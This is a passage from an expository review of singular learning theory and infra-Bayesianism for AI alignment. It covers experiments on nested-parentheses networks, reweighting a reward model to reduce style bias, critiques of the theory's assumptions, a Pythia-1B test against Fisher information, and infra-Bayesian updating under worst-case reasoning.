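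Both solutions have zero loss on the training data, so SLT says that the Bayesian posterior should prefer the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet looked for training examples that would raise the LLC of one solution more than the other's, using susceptibilities from 30 trained models. They found two useful types:

- "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. Adding more of them should make nesting more complex and favor counting.
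- "Almost equal" sequences have nearly equal numbers of both parentheses, with two extra of one kind, and tend to close parentheses before opening them. Adding more of them should make counting more complex and favor nesting.

Both methods reject all these sequences, so the extra examples are not direct evidence for either one. Wang and Murfet trained 100 networks on each dataset. On the original data, the networks gave the answer that nesting requires for 31 percent of the omitted sequences on average. With more almost-nested examples, the average fell to 0.4 percent, and all 100 networks learned to count. The average rose from 31 to 49.7 percent when the data instead had more almost-equal examples.

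The LLC measurements agreed with the explanation in only one of the two cases. Almost-nested examples raised the LLC of the nesting solution and hardly changed the LLC of the counting solution, as the researchers intended. Almost-equal examples were supposed to raise the LLC of counting, but they lowered both LLCs, nesting's much more than counting's. The difference between the two LLCs still moved in the intended direction, which may be why the training results did too. Wang and Murfet suggest that they changed the data too much for a method based on small changes.

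This is probably the most informative result in the series. The researchers predicted an effect on the LLC and an effect on training, and reported that one prediction failed. The successful prediction also supports the idea that ordinary training finds the solutions a Bayesian posterior would prefer, which SLT depends on but nobody has proved. The evidence comes from tiny networks and a task with two known solutions, so it is unclear how well the method would work when the possible solutions are unknown.

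### From agents to a reward model

In January 2026, Chris Elliott and colleagues extended the theory to agents in a study of stagewise reinforcement learning, estimating the LLC with regret in place of the usual loss. By the same reasoning as before, an agent with little experience should prefer simple policies with high regret, then move to more complex policies with lower regret as evidence accumulates. This work brings SLT closer to Kosoy's subject, but it measures the regret of trained networks, whereas her theorems concern what an agent can guarantee.

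In September 2026, a more practical test followed in *Patterning in Practice*, where Wang, Elizabeth Donoway and Murfet tried to correct a bias in a reward model with 9 billion parameters. Companies use reward models to train chatbots, so biases in these models can affect how the chatbots behave. One common bias is a preference for long answers with elaborate formatting. In public collections of human preferences, people chose the longer answer 56 to 63 percent of the time, and reward models exaggerate this tendency.

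The researchers built their reward model from Google's Gemma 2 9B and trained it on about 75,000 pairs of answers, each with one preferred answer. They measured the bias with RM-Bench, a test that presents right and wrong answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The right answer has the more elaborate style in Easy comparisons, both answers have the same style in Normal ones, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in Hard ones. The original reward model chose correctly in 87.6 percent of Easy comparisons but only 42.4 percent of Hard ones, which is worse than guessing.

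They then calculated how each training pair affected the loss on the three parts of the test. They aimed to raise the loss on Easy, lower it on Hard and lower it slightly on Normal. From these targets they calculated a weight for every training pair, and they retrained the model with these weights. A second version set separate targets for chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety question, making 15 targets instead of three. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, averaged over five training runs. RewardBench 2 is a separate test.

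| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted, 3 targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Reweighted, 15 targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With three targets, accuracy on the Hard part rose by 14.2 percentage points (standard error 1.2), and the gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17. But accuracy on Easy fell by almost as much as it rose on Hard, and it also fell slightly when both answers had the same style. The model relied less on style but did not get better at recognizing correct answers. Accuracy on Hard chat questions rose from 29.9 to 65.9 percent, while on code it hardly changed.

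Because length was the main problem, the researchers also tested whether weights based on length alone would work as well. These weights overcorrected the bias and hurt performance on RewardBench 2 much more than the patterning weights did. The patterning weights correlated only weakly with length. They also tended to favor a group of training pairs that other researchers had created specifically to reduce style bias, which suggests that the method had found something relevant.

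SteerRM, a competing method, uses sparse autoencoders to suppress formatting features while a reward model is running. Its main version improved scores on the Hard part by at most 10.3 points, and a version that used RM-Bench itself to find the features improved them by at most 13.2. These figures are for other reward models, so the comparison is approximate. SteerRM requires no training, whereas calculating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors and each new target requires another training run.

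The three-target version had one serious side effect. The model's accuracy fell from 96.3 to 52.2 percent on the Easy version of the safety questions that sound dangerous but deserve an answer. Wang, Donoway and Murfet suspected that the cause was the low weight patterning had given to 2,112 training pairs in which people preferred a full answer to a much shorter refusal. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. When the researchers set their weights back to 1 and retrained the model, accuracy fell by 13.3 points instead of 44.1, and the improvement on the Hard part remained. They had stated the cause before running this test, and it explained about two-thirds of the loss.

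The study is the clearest case of intervention so far, but its main result is not a precise prediction. The researchers chose the three-target setting after trying several targets and strengths. RM-Bench both defined the targets and measured success, and the researchers had consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the settings. The changes to the data were also far too large for the linear approximation. Some weights became negative, and for those pairs the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers. This affected 5.3 percent of pairs with three targets and 18.1 percent with 15. The researchers say the theory supplied only the direction of the change, and that its usefulness at this strength is an empirical finding.

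SLT's contribution is also less clear here than in the experiment with parentheses. The targets were benchmark scores, not LLCs or internal circuits. Statisticians knew before anyone applied SLT to alignment that a covariance shows how a posterior responds to reweighted data. The method is also closely related to influence functions, an older way of tracing a model's behavior to its training examples. SLT provides a proof that the susceptibility estimates become accurate under ideal conditions. A skeptic could accept the practical result and still doubt SLT's claims about complexity and phase transitions.

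### The largest models so far

The largest language model with published LLC estimates in this series has 6.9 billion parameters, and the largest with susceptibilities is the 9-billion-parameter reward model. Wang, Donoway and Murfet also reused the weights from that model to train others, without calculating new susceptibilities. The intervention raised accuracy on the Hard part by 13.6 points for a Gemma 2 model with 27 billion parameters, although nobody took an SLT measurement of that model. The gain was 16.0 points for a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, but only 2.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture.

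None of these is a frontier model (one of the most capable systems of its time). Gordon and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that susceptibility analysis had not yet been demonstrated at that scale. *Patterning in Practice* describes its experiment as the first use of patterning beyond small models and synthetic tasks. The more recent survey of applications by Ji and colleagues lists nothing larger than the 9-billion-parameter model. Published measurements have therefore not reached the scale that Timaeus planned for in early 2025.

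The amount of computation alone may not rule this out. If it grew in proportion to the number of parameters, calculating susceptibilities for a 500-billion-parameter model on the same data would take about 110,000 processor hours. The Gemma results suggest that developers might also calculate weights on a small model and use them on a larger one of the same family. But patterning would also require access to the training data and the means to retrain the model. For most frontier models, only the company that built the model has both.

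## Whether the measurements test the theory

The experiments so far show that quantities from SLT respond to real changes in networks. These quantities could do so even if SLT described networks badly, just as thermometers worked while physicists still believed that heat was a fluid. Critics argue that SLT does not explain why networks generalize, that its theorems may not apply to networks of realistic size, and that it describes Bayesian learning while engineers use gradient descent. The study of Pythia-1B raises the more concrete concern that Fisher information, a much older statistic, may account for most of what LLC estimates measure.

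### Whether a low learning coefficient means a simple function

Joar Skalse, who has worked on generalization in neural networks, raised the first objection in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, a post from late 2023. A polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 data points will normally do badly on new ones, but a neural network with 500,000 parameters trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits does well, and adding parameters usually helps. Training must somehow favor simple functions among the many that fit the data. In popular accounts of SLT, this happens because the posterior comes to concentrate in regions with a low learning coefficient, where the functions are supposedly simple. Skalse accepts that the posterior concentrates there but disputes that a low coefficient means a simple function.

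His example is a learner with 15 parameters that fits polynomials of the form

*f(x)* = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃*x* + θ₄θ₅θ₆*x*² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀*x*³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅*x*⁴.

The learner sees a single data point, (1, 1), which many of these polynomials fit, from the constant 1 to *x*⁴. Skalse argues that the more complex solutions have lower learning coefficients, because more changes to the parameters leave the function the same. The learner would then be biased toward complexity.

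The details of the example are not quite right. With enough data to identify the polynomial, the loss near a solution behaves like a sum of five squared errors, one for each power of *x*. Each adds 1/2 to the learning coefficient whether or not the true polynomial contains that power, so the coefficient is 5/2 for every polynomial in the example, from the constant 1 to *x*⁴. The multiplicity differs, but it slightly favors the constant. With only the one data point, the coefficient is 1/2 everywhere. Murfet replied that he was not sure which function had the lower coefficient, but he agreed that someone could construct an example of the kind Skalse wanted. The model by Lau and colleagues that mixes a simple function with a random lookup table is such an example, so Skalse's general point still holds.

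He also gives a more abstract argument. The functions a learner tends to learn depend on its prior and on the map from its parameters to the functions they compute. SLT's theorems hold for a very wide range of priors and maps, so he thinks they cannot show which functions neural networks in particular tend to learn.

Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, found this puzzling. The learning coefficient depends on the data distribution, the prior and the map, and the polynomial example relies on an awkward choice of map. He pointed to Watanabe's theorem that the expected error of Bayesian prediction on new data is about λ/*n*. If λ is 50 and there are 100,000 examples, this is 0.0005. Forré considers the theorem a satisfying answer about Bayesian learning, but he suggested that deep learning researchers are interested in something else, such as small datasets and networks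 trained by gradient descent.

Forré is right that the coefficient λ takes the map into account. But the theorem does not give the value of λ for a given network and dataset. It explains a low error once λ is known to be low, but it does not explain why λ should be low for networks that learn from images or text.

Murfet conceded much the same. He distinguished between how models with so many parameters can generalize at all and why neural networks do so on the data people care about. He thought SLT came close to answering the first question, apart from gaps involving finite data, gradient descent and the technical condition that can fail when no setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution. It does not answer the second, because nobody knows what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models or what makes a dataset natural. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism,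 and later added a note to *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* directing readers to Murfet's version. Murfet also accepted that introductory posts had given some readers the impression that SLT had answered the second question.

Skalse prefers an explanation without SLT, in which random weights produce simple functions exponentially more often than complex ones, and gradient descent behaves roughly like choosing at random among the weights that fit the data. He acknowledges that it is still unclear exactly which kind of complexity networks are biased against. He also thinks phase transitions would be hard to study this way, and expects SLT to be useful for them. Murfet also saw the current value of SLT in studying phase transitions.

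The objection therefore only slightly weakens the studies of developmental stages, which did not try to explain generalization. It is a good reason for caution when a researcher treats a low LLC as a sign that a network will do well on new data. It applies less to the experiment with nested parentheses, because Wang and Murfet measured the LLCs of two known solutions in the same architecture and did not have to assume that the solution with the lower LLC was simpler in any other sense.

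### Whether the theorems apply at realistic sizes

Skalse had also complained that SLT concentrates on the limit of infinite data, where older theories already explain why learners generalize. Dmitry Vaintrob makes a more detailed argument about this limit in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. He has used the LLC estimator in research with Nina Panickssery and admires much of the experimental work, but he objects to the claim that singularities explain the results.

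Vaintrob would describe the measurements in physics terms. If 1/*n*β is a temperature, the LLC estimator divides the average rise in loss by the temperature. Physicists call this kind of quantity a heat capacity, the energy a system absorbs per degree. Every system has one, whether or not its loss has singularities. According to SLT, the value also settles at a constant at low temperatures, and that constant depends on the geometry of the loss around a singularity. A researcher can measure a heat capacity, and find that it tracks something interesting, without relying on that claim.

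He gives two reasons to doubt that the claim holds for real networks. One is their size. SLT's formula for the free energy leaves out terms that stay bounded as the data grow, but these terms can be large in a network with many weights. Suppose two solutions differ in λ by 100. With a million data points, the λ log *n* term favors the simpler solution by about 1,400. In a network with a million weights, the omitted terms would cancel this advantage if they favored the other solution by 0.0014 per weight. Vaintrob warns that in the worst case, the data needed to guarantee SLT's prediction grow exponentially with some power of the number of parameters.

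His other reason is that singularities have to be exact. Researchers usually find a singularity in a simplified description of what a network computes, and the real network only approximates that description, as when it uses smooth units to approximate a polynomial. Almost any small discrepancy removes the singularity, and SLT's prediction for infinite data is then the same as for an ordinary model. The exceptions are singularities that come from some redundancies built into the architecture.

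The loss *w*⁴ + 0.0001*w*² is an example. The second term raises the learning coefficient from 1/4 to 1/2, and would do so even if it were a million times smaller. But the exact average in the LLC formula, without a Gaussian term, gives about 0.27 for *n*β = 1 million and 0.37 for *n*β = 100 million. At realistic amounts of data, the approximate singularity can therefore be a better guide than the true limit. Vaintrob allows for such cases but thinks researchers should find out when they occur instead of assuming that they do.

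In a large network, small discrepancies may come in every size, so no amount of data cleanly separates the directions that matter from those that do not. Vaintrob's main example is approximating a weight matrix by a product of two smaller ones. The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it acts in each of several independent directions. SLT makes a distinctive prediction if some singular values are exactly zero and the rest are well above zero. In real networks the values decline gradually, with the *i*-th roughly proportional to *i*^(−α) for an α between 0.3 and 0.5. If α is 0.5 and the first value is 1, the 100th is 0.1 and the 101st is 0.0995, so there is no natural cutoff. Vaintrob reports that treating the small values as zero gives the wrong answer even for how the free energy grows with the amount of data. He leaves out much of the mathematics, so readers cannot easily check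 this.

In another of Vaintrob's examples, networks learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Other researchers analyzed this task with mean field theory, a method from physics for systems with many interacting parts. They predicted that each neuron's weights behave, to a first approximation, like random draws from a fixed distribution, and experiments confirmed this. The free energy then depends mainly on the number of neurons and on an integral over this distribution, not on a singularity. Vaintrob points out that the result is not a rational number, whereas a learning coefficient always is.

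A defender of SLT, replying to a similar objection in another discussion, denied that SLT is a theory of infinite data. Its central results concern the difference between the loss on a finite sample and the expected loss, and Watanabe's textbooks contain many examples where the effects appear with modest amounts of data. The formulas become more accurate as the data grow, like many approximations in physics, and only experiments can show when they are accurate enough. The skeptic answered that one could also estimate the omitted terms or work out some cases exactly. The skeptic guessed that networks usually begin to prefer the functions that generalize before there is enough data for SLT's main terms to dominate, and suggested that defenders could commit to the opposite prediction.

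The tests on deep linear networks do not settle the dispute. The estimates were accurate even for the largest of these networks, so size alone does not make the method inaccurate. But the artificial data made the singularities exact and left out the discrepancies that worry Vaintrob.

If he is right, most of the experiments on language models are still good evidence for a statistical physics of learning, but weaker evidence for the part of the theory that uses algebraic geometry, which distinguishes SLT from other Bayesian accounts. Susceptibilities, for example, require only a posterior and a covariance.

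### Whether gradient descent resembles Bayesian sampling

All of this concerns Bayesian learning, but engineers do not train networks by sampling from a posterior. Skalse criticizes SLT on other grounds but does not consider this a serious problem, because he thinks experiments show that training and Bayesian sampling are quite similar. Other skeptics think they differ meaningfully. The defender of SLT expected researchers to find that the posterior probabilities of different regions largely determine where training runs go, but said that this work remained to be done.

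Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026) attempt part of this in *Almost Bayesian*. They study stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the training method that adjusts a network's weights after each small batch of data, and treat a network late in training like a particle drifting through porous rock. In open water, the particle's typical distance from its starting point grows with the square root of time, so it needs four times as long to get twice as far. In rock, dead ends and narrow passages slow it down. In their experiments on small networks, the weights moved faster than the square-root rule early in training and more slowly later.

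In their model, the distance grows as *t*^(1/*k*) late in training, with

*k* = 2λ/*d*.

Here λ is the LLC at the current weights, and *d* describes how quickly training can reach the low-loss space around them. If λ is 20 and *d* is 10, then *k* is 4, and it takes 16 times as long for the weights to move twice as far.

They then ask where the weights would end up if training continued until their probability distribution stopped changing. Within a small region, the answer is

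*p(w)* ∝ exp(−γ*L(w)*/*D*),

where γ is the strength with which the gradient pulls the weights downhill and *D* says how freely they drift. (This γ is unrelated to the one in the LLC estimator.) For *n* data points, the corresponding factor in the Bayesian posterior is exp(−*nL(w)*). Both expressions fall exponentially as the loss rises and differ only in the number that multiplies the loss. SGD would therefore behave locally like a tempered posterior, at a temperature that depends on the learning coefficient through *D*. They report experiments on several models and datasets that support this picture.

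The derivation assumes that batches are large enough that the differences between them do not dominate training, and that the remaining noise is Gaussian. It also assumes that a single number *D* is a good substitute for the different speeds at which the weights drift in different directions, that the learning coefficient is nearly constant within the region, and that the distribution reaches a steady state. The 2025 preprint claimed the result for SGD with reasonable settings, while the abstract of the conference version restricts it to "vanilla SGD" and says that the steady state may not exist.

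The assumption of a constant coefficient matters most for SLT, because SLT's distinctive prediction is about which region learning ends up in when regions have different coefficients, and this result covers only one region at a time. Hennick and De Baerdemacker note that SGD may be unable to reach some of the regions that the posterior favors, so training might end up in different ones. Developers also usually train language models with Adam instead of plain SGD, and they stop when the model is good enough, whether or not its weights have settled into a stable distribution. The experiment with parentheses did test a choice between two solutions, but only in tiny networks.

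### Fisher information as a rival explanation

Even if ordinary training did sample from a posterior, the LLC might say little that simpler statistics do not. Fisher information, which statisticians have used since the 1920s, measures how quickly a model's predictions change as its parameters change. For a coin with a probability *w* of heads, it is

*F* = 1/(*w*(1 − *w*)).

Changing *w* by a small amount *u* moves the predictions by about ½*Fu*² in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. *F* is 4 for a fair coin and about 11 for a coin with *w* = 0.9, so the same small change in *w* moves the predictions for the second coin nearly three times as far.

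A network has a whole matrix of Fisher information. Its eigenvalues μ₁, μ₂, … give the sensitivity of the predictions in independent directions, and their sum is the Fisher trace. For a quadratic loss, the LLC estimate is the earlier formula for a single direction, added up over all the eigenvalues:

λ̂ = ½ · Σ τ*r*²μᵢ / (1 + τ*r*²μᵢ).

Here τ stands for *n*β and *r* for the typical distance that the Gaussian term lets each weight move. When τ*r*² is small, the estimate is proportional to the Fisher trace, which is the sum of the sensitivities in all directions. When τ*r*² is large, each sensitive direction contributes about 1/2 regardless of how sensitive it is, so the estimate is about half the number of sensitive directions.

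The Fisher matrix is enough to measure redundancy if the number of sensitive directions stays the same throughout a small neighborhood of the trained weights. The LLC is then half that number. SLT is needed when the loss has a more complicated shape, such as *w*⁴, whose curvature at the minimum is zero, or a cross where two valleys meet. To find out whether these shapes matter in practice, researchers have to compute an LLC estimate and the part of it that the Fisher matrix accounts for on the same network.

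### The test on Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues did this for Pythia-1B at all 154 released checkpoints. They divided the model into 144 components, made up of eight attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP) in each of its 16 layers. An MLP is a block that processes each position in the text separately. They asked whether the components that matter most to a computation are also those whose weights the data constrain most tightly, and whether the two properties change at the same time.

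The computation was bracket matching. After "( [", the next closing bracket has to be "]". The main test used 128 random strings with four types of bracket. By the end of training, Pythia-1B predicted the correct closing bracket 59.5 percent of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually also legal there. When the researchers compared only the four closing brackets, the model ranked the right one first 86 percent of the time.

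Ji and colleagues first identified the circuit without using any geometry. They switched off components one at a time, traced how information flows between them, and assigned 26 of them to five stages. Early components encode the brackets and track which ones are open. Later ones identify the type that must close next, map it to a closing bracket and shape the final prediction. The researchers then removed only the information about open brackets from the relevant components. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4 to 14.8 percent, while removing random information of the same size left it between 58.4 and 62.6 percent. The study therefore had an independently established mechanism to compare with the geometry. Earlier SLT work on models of this size had lacked such a mechanism.

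They measured the geometry only where the model's predictions hardly changed. They also used each checkpoint's own predictions as the reference instead of the correct answers. Changing the weights then cannot reduce the divergence from those predictions, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum, which avoids the problem of estimating an LLC on a slope. But the measurement no longer describes the loss that training was reducing.

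Within this region, SLT had almost nothing to explain beyond Fisher information. For small changes to the weights, the true divergence differed from the quadratic approximation by a median of 0.04 percent. In most of the LLC estimates they checked at larger values of τ*r*², the correction for higher-order terms was well below 1 percent.

The Fisher trace changed along with the components' causal effects. For each component, the researchers took its Fisher trace and the effect of switching it off, and ranked how much each changed between neighboring checkpoints. After they removed what the model's overall loss, the size of the weights and the training step could predict, the median correlation between the two sets of ranks was 0.51, and the correlation was positive for 97 percent of components. The results were much the same on an independent set of strings.

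But replacing each component's own causal effect with the typical effect across the whole model gave a correlation of 0.50 with the component's Fisher trace. The correlation was also similar for components in the circuit (0.56) and outside it (0.49). The trace therefore mostly reflects change in the model as a whole, and is a poor way to identify which components are taking on a role.

Two other measurements were more specific to individual components. The gain Fisher measures how much the predictions change when a component's output becomes slightly stronger or weaker. Its correlation with the component's own causal effect was 0.97, compared with 0.12 for the typical effect across the model. The high correlation is partly expected, because turning a component down slightly is a mild version of switching it off. The second measurement was the LLC estimate at a large τ*r*², where it counts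 constrained directions. Of these measurements, it is the closest to the LLC that SLT defines. Its correlation was 0.40 with a component's own effect and 0.13 with the typical effect. The correlation with a component's own effect was 0.47 outside the bracket circuit but only 0.09 inside it.

A simple model shows how the count can stay the same while a circuit grows. Suppose a component's output is *s* times a parameter with a trained value of 1. The learning coefficient is 1/2 for every positive *s*, because there is always one constrained direction. But the effect of setting the parameter to zero is proportional to *s*², so it becomes 100 times as large when *s* grows tenfold. Ji and colleagues think that the circuit's components in Pythia-1B similarly gain influence during training along directions that were already constrained. If so, a flat LLC curve does not show that a component has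 stopped developing.

The count is also consistent with Vaintrob's argument. According to SLT, the estimate should level off at the true coefficient as τ grows. In Pythia-1B it rose about fourfold for each tenfold increase in τ*r*² up to a million, and faster after that. The eigenvalues had no gap between sensitive and insensitive directions, so a larger τ always added more of them to the count. This does not refute the theorem about the limit, but the estimate depends heavily on the settings, and nobody can read the true coefficient from it.

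Some results went beyond Fisher information. For 43 pairs of components in the circuit, the researchers measured how each component changes the network's response to the other. They compared this with the extra effect of switching off both, after accounting for the Fisher matrix. The median correlations were between 0.14 and 0.16 on three new sets of strings, and about 0.05 for pairs outside the circuit. The difference was small but appeared in all three sets.

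The study covers one model and one artificial task. At the final checkpoint, an LLC estimate for each component had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the effect of switching that component off. On brackets in natural text, where the researchers had not identified the circuit, the correlation was only 0.16. When the weights were scaled differently, the two correlations were 0.86 and 0.56. The results therefore depend on how the weights are scaled, even though scaling has no effect on the true LLC.

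### How far the sampler moves the weights

Ji and colleagues did not use SGLD, the sampling method in most SLT studies, because it did not stay close enough to the trained weights. They had tested it with standard settings from a widely used library, on the whole model and on five single components at four checkpoints. After 160 steps, the typical weight had moved by about three or seven times its own size, depending on the step size. For every setting, all 48 runs ended outside the region where the model's predictions were preserved. With the smaller steps, the sampler also improved the model's performance on the test strings, so the LLC estimates were mostly negative.

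The cause is the noise that SGLD adds at every step. In a model with a billion weights, the noise was hundreds of times stronger than the loss gradient. The researchers' own initial settings made the gradient even weaker relative to the noise, and the loss of the full model rose from 1.4 to 10.6. Guessing tokens at random from the vocabulary would give a loss of 10.8, so the sampled models retained almost nothing the original model had learned.

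A stronger Gaussian term can hold the weights in place. Limiting their movement to a twentieth of a typical weight would require a strength of about 700,000, compared with 100 in the standard settings. At that strength, the samples depend almost entirely on the Gaussian term rather than the loss. Ji and colleagues conclude that tuning SGLD cannot solve the problem and that researchers have to restrict the samples to a chosen region. The reward-model experiment in *Patterning in Practice* used a strength of 50,000, which in Pythia-1B would allow movements of about a fifth of a typical weight. The finding may therefore apply less to that experiment than to studies with a weaker Gaussian term.

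Samples that travel so far do not estimate the LLC as SLT defines it, but they may still contain information. In the small transformers that Hoogland and colleagues studied, the LLC curve showed boundaries between stages that statistics based on curvature did not show clearly. In Pythia-1B, the long-range SGLD estimate rose along with the model's ability to represent the distance to the last unclosed bracket, with a correlation of 0.46, and none of the local measurements did. The correlation between neighboring checkpoints was only 0.02, so the two quantities may only share another slow trend. If the relationship is more than a shared trend, the estimate reflects something about the wider shape of the loss that neither Fisher information nor SLT's limit describes.

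## What infra-Bayesianism defines and proves

Infra-Bayesianism (IB) is meant for nonrealizability, where none of an agent's hypotheses fully describes the world. This is normal for an agent that is part of the world, because its hypotheses must all be simpler than that world. IB lets a hypothesis describe part of the world and leave the rest open. Its main theorems concern how well an agent can learn and act using such hypotheses.

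### Why more hypotheses do not help

The learner in the earlier coin example had only two hypotheses, but a learner with many more can also fail. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to IB, considers a learner that allows every possible bias of the coin and at first treats them all as equally likely. After *n* tosses with *h* heads, Bayes' rule gives the next head a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Suppose the coin shows one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before. After ten runs, with 341 heads and 682 tails, the learner gives tails a probability of 0.67. The next 1,024 tosses are all heads, but for the first 341 of them the learner still considers tails more likely. The same error lasts for more tosses in each later run, so the predictions never converge.

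The introduction also describes an opponent who can exploit a Bayesian. An agent called Omega chooses one of two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer, and Bob may bet on the answer. He wins $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong. Bob assumes that his bet cannot influence the answer, so he expects to be right at least half the time and to gain at least 5 cents per bet. But Omega is good at predicting both the answers and Bob. Bob would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega asks one that he will get wrong, so he loses 47.5 cents per bet on average.

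An infra-Bayesian agent can use a hypothesis that includes every way Omega might choose the question. Whatever answers the agent plans to give, it loses money on average in at least one of these cases. Refusing to bet always gives zero, so the agent refuses.

A reader of the introduction questioned whether an agent needs to be able to compute its hypotheses. Suppose an unknown rule assigns a number to every graph (a set of points with lines between some of them). The rule always gives either the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to one another, or the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Nobody knows a fast way to compute either number for large graphs, but the agent can still identify the rule with one query. It can ask about a graph of 50 points that are all connected to one another, where the answer is 50 under the first rule and 1 under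 the second.

Another participant accepted the example but thought such cases were rare outside contrived problems. A practical learner needs a class of hypotheses that people can write down without already knowing how the world works, and that it can feasibly learn from. Such a class is very unlikely to contain an exact description of the universe. The reader's example weakens the argument that an agent must be able to simulate its world, but this practical reason for expecting nonrealizability remains.

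### Credal sets and the worst case

The simplest IB hypothesis is a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that the set contains every mixture of its members, and closed means that it includes its boundary. If *f* gives the reward for each outcome, the lower expectation of *f* over a credal set *K* is

E_*K*[*f*] = min E_μ[*f*], over all μ in *K*.

Under the maximin rule, the agent chooses the action with the highest lower expectation. Adding mixtures or boundary points to a set never changes its worst expected value, so theorists can require sets to be closed and convex without affecting any decision.

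Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), illustrates the rule with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from a given urn has a given color. People usually value red and black equally but pay less for a bet on the second urn. No single probability of red can explain this, because if red has probability *p*, the two bets on an urn are worth 100*p* and 100(1 − *p*) dollars, which add up to $100 for either urn. If a person's credal set for the second urn instead contains every probability of red from 0.4 to 0.6, the worst case is a probability of 0.4 for a bet on red and 0.6 for a bet on black, so each bet is worth $40.

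The same urn shows why a maximin agent may want to act at random. If the agent tosses a fair coin to decide which color to bet on, its expected payoff is $50 whatever the urn contains. A Bayesian agent never gains by randomizing, because one of its options is always at least as good as any mixture of them.

The agent follows the same rule it would use in a game against an opponent who wants it to lose. Kosoy uses this opponent to express caution mathematically when probabilities are unknown, and does not suppose that a real adversary exists. The agent's caution depends entirely on the set. If the set for the second urn contained every probability from 0 to 1, a bet on either color would be worth nothing.

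An agent using IB can still use ordinary probabilities where it has good reason to. Suppose that under one hypothesis the probability of heads is between 0.2 and 0.6, and under another it is exactly 0.8. If the agent gives each hypothesis a probability of one half, a bet that pays $1 on heads is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 50 cents. If it has no basis for such weights, it combines the hypotheses into one set, and the bet is worth 20 cents.

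### How the agent updates without abandoning its plan

A learning agent also has to revise its credal sets as it observes the world. If it simply applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in a set separately, it may abandon a good plan for no good reason.

Suppose the agent considers two distributions, μ₁ and μ₂. An event *L* has probability 0.5 under μ₁ and 0.9 under μ₂. If *L* does not happen, the agent receives a reward of 1. If it does, the agent chooses between two actions. Action A has an expected reward of 0.2 under μ₁ and 0.4 under μ₂, while action B gives 0.3 under both.

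Before anything happens, a plan to take action A is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 under μ₁ and 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46 under μ₂, so its worst case is 0.46. The worst case for action B is 0.37, so the agent plans to take action A. Then *L* happens. If the agent applies Bayes' rule to each distribution, the worst case for action A becomes 0.2 and the worst case for action B becomes 0.3, so it switches to action B even though its plan already allowed for *L*.

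It switches because Bayes' rule discards what would have happened without *L*. Over the whole problem, μ₁ is the more favorable distribution for action A, since it gives the agent a 50 percent chance of a reward of 1. Once the update discards that chance, μ₁ looks like the worst case.

IB keeps this information by attaching an extra number to each distribution. An a-measure (short for affine measure) is a pair (λμ, *b*), where μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a scale factor and *b* is a constant. Neither λ nor *b* is negative. Its value for a reward function *f* is

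λ · E_μ[*f*] + *b*.

When the agent observes *L*, it changes each a-measure as follows:

(λμ, *b*) → (λμ*L*, *b* + λμ((1 − *L*)*g*)).

Here μ*L* is the part of μ in which *L* happens, without the usual rescaling to a total of 1. The function *g* gives the total reward for each history, and μ((1 − *L*)*g*) is the expected reward from the histories that *L* rules out. The update adds this reward to the constant.

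In the example, both a-measures start with λ = 1 and *b* = 0. After the update, μ₁ has a total probability of 0.5 and a constant of 0.5, while μ₂ has 0.9 and 0.1. Action A is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.6 under μ₁ and 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.46 under μ₂. Action A had the same values in the original plan, and μ₂ is still the worst case.

The agent then rescales the values so that a constant reward of 0 is worth 0 and a constant reward of 1 is worth 1. With the updated a-measures, these rewards have worst cases of 0.1 and 1, so the agent subtracts 0.1 from every value and divides the result by 0.9. This gives action A a worst case of 0.4.

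| | Value of the plan before *L* | After *L*, Bayes' rule on each distribution | After *L*, IB update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A under μ₁ | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Action A under μ₂ | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Action A, worst case | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Action B under μ₁ | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Action B under μ₂ | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Action B, worst case | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Rescaling subtracts a constant from every value and divides the result by a positive constant, so it cannot change which action is best. For an agent that follows the IB update, the action it planned therefore remains best after the update.

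An infradistribution is a set of a-measures that satisfies the two rescaling conditions. Aryal and colleagues use this definition for problems with finitely many outcomes, while the general theory also allows infinite sets and measures with negative parts. A credal set is the special case in which every λ is 1 and every *b* is 0. If an infradistribution contains only one a-measure, rescaling removes the constant and the IB update reduces to Bayes' rule.

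A drawback of this consistency is that the agent has to keep track of rewards from histories that did not happen, and these can depend on what it would have done in them. Someone could also object that once *L* has happened, only the remaining rewards matter, so the agent should choose action B, which guarantees 0.3, over action A, which might give 0.2. Under IB, the agent follows the plan it made beforehand.

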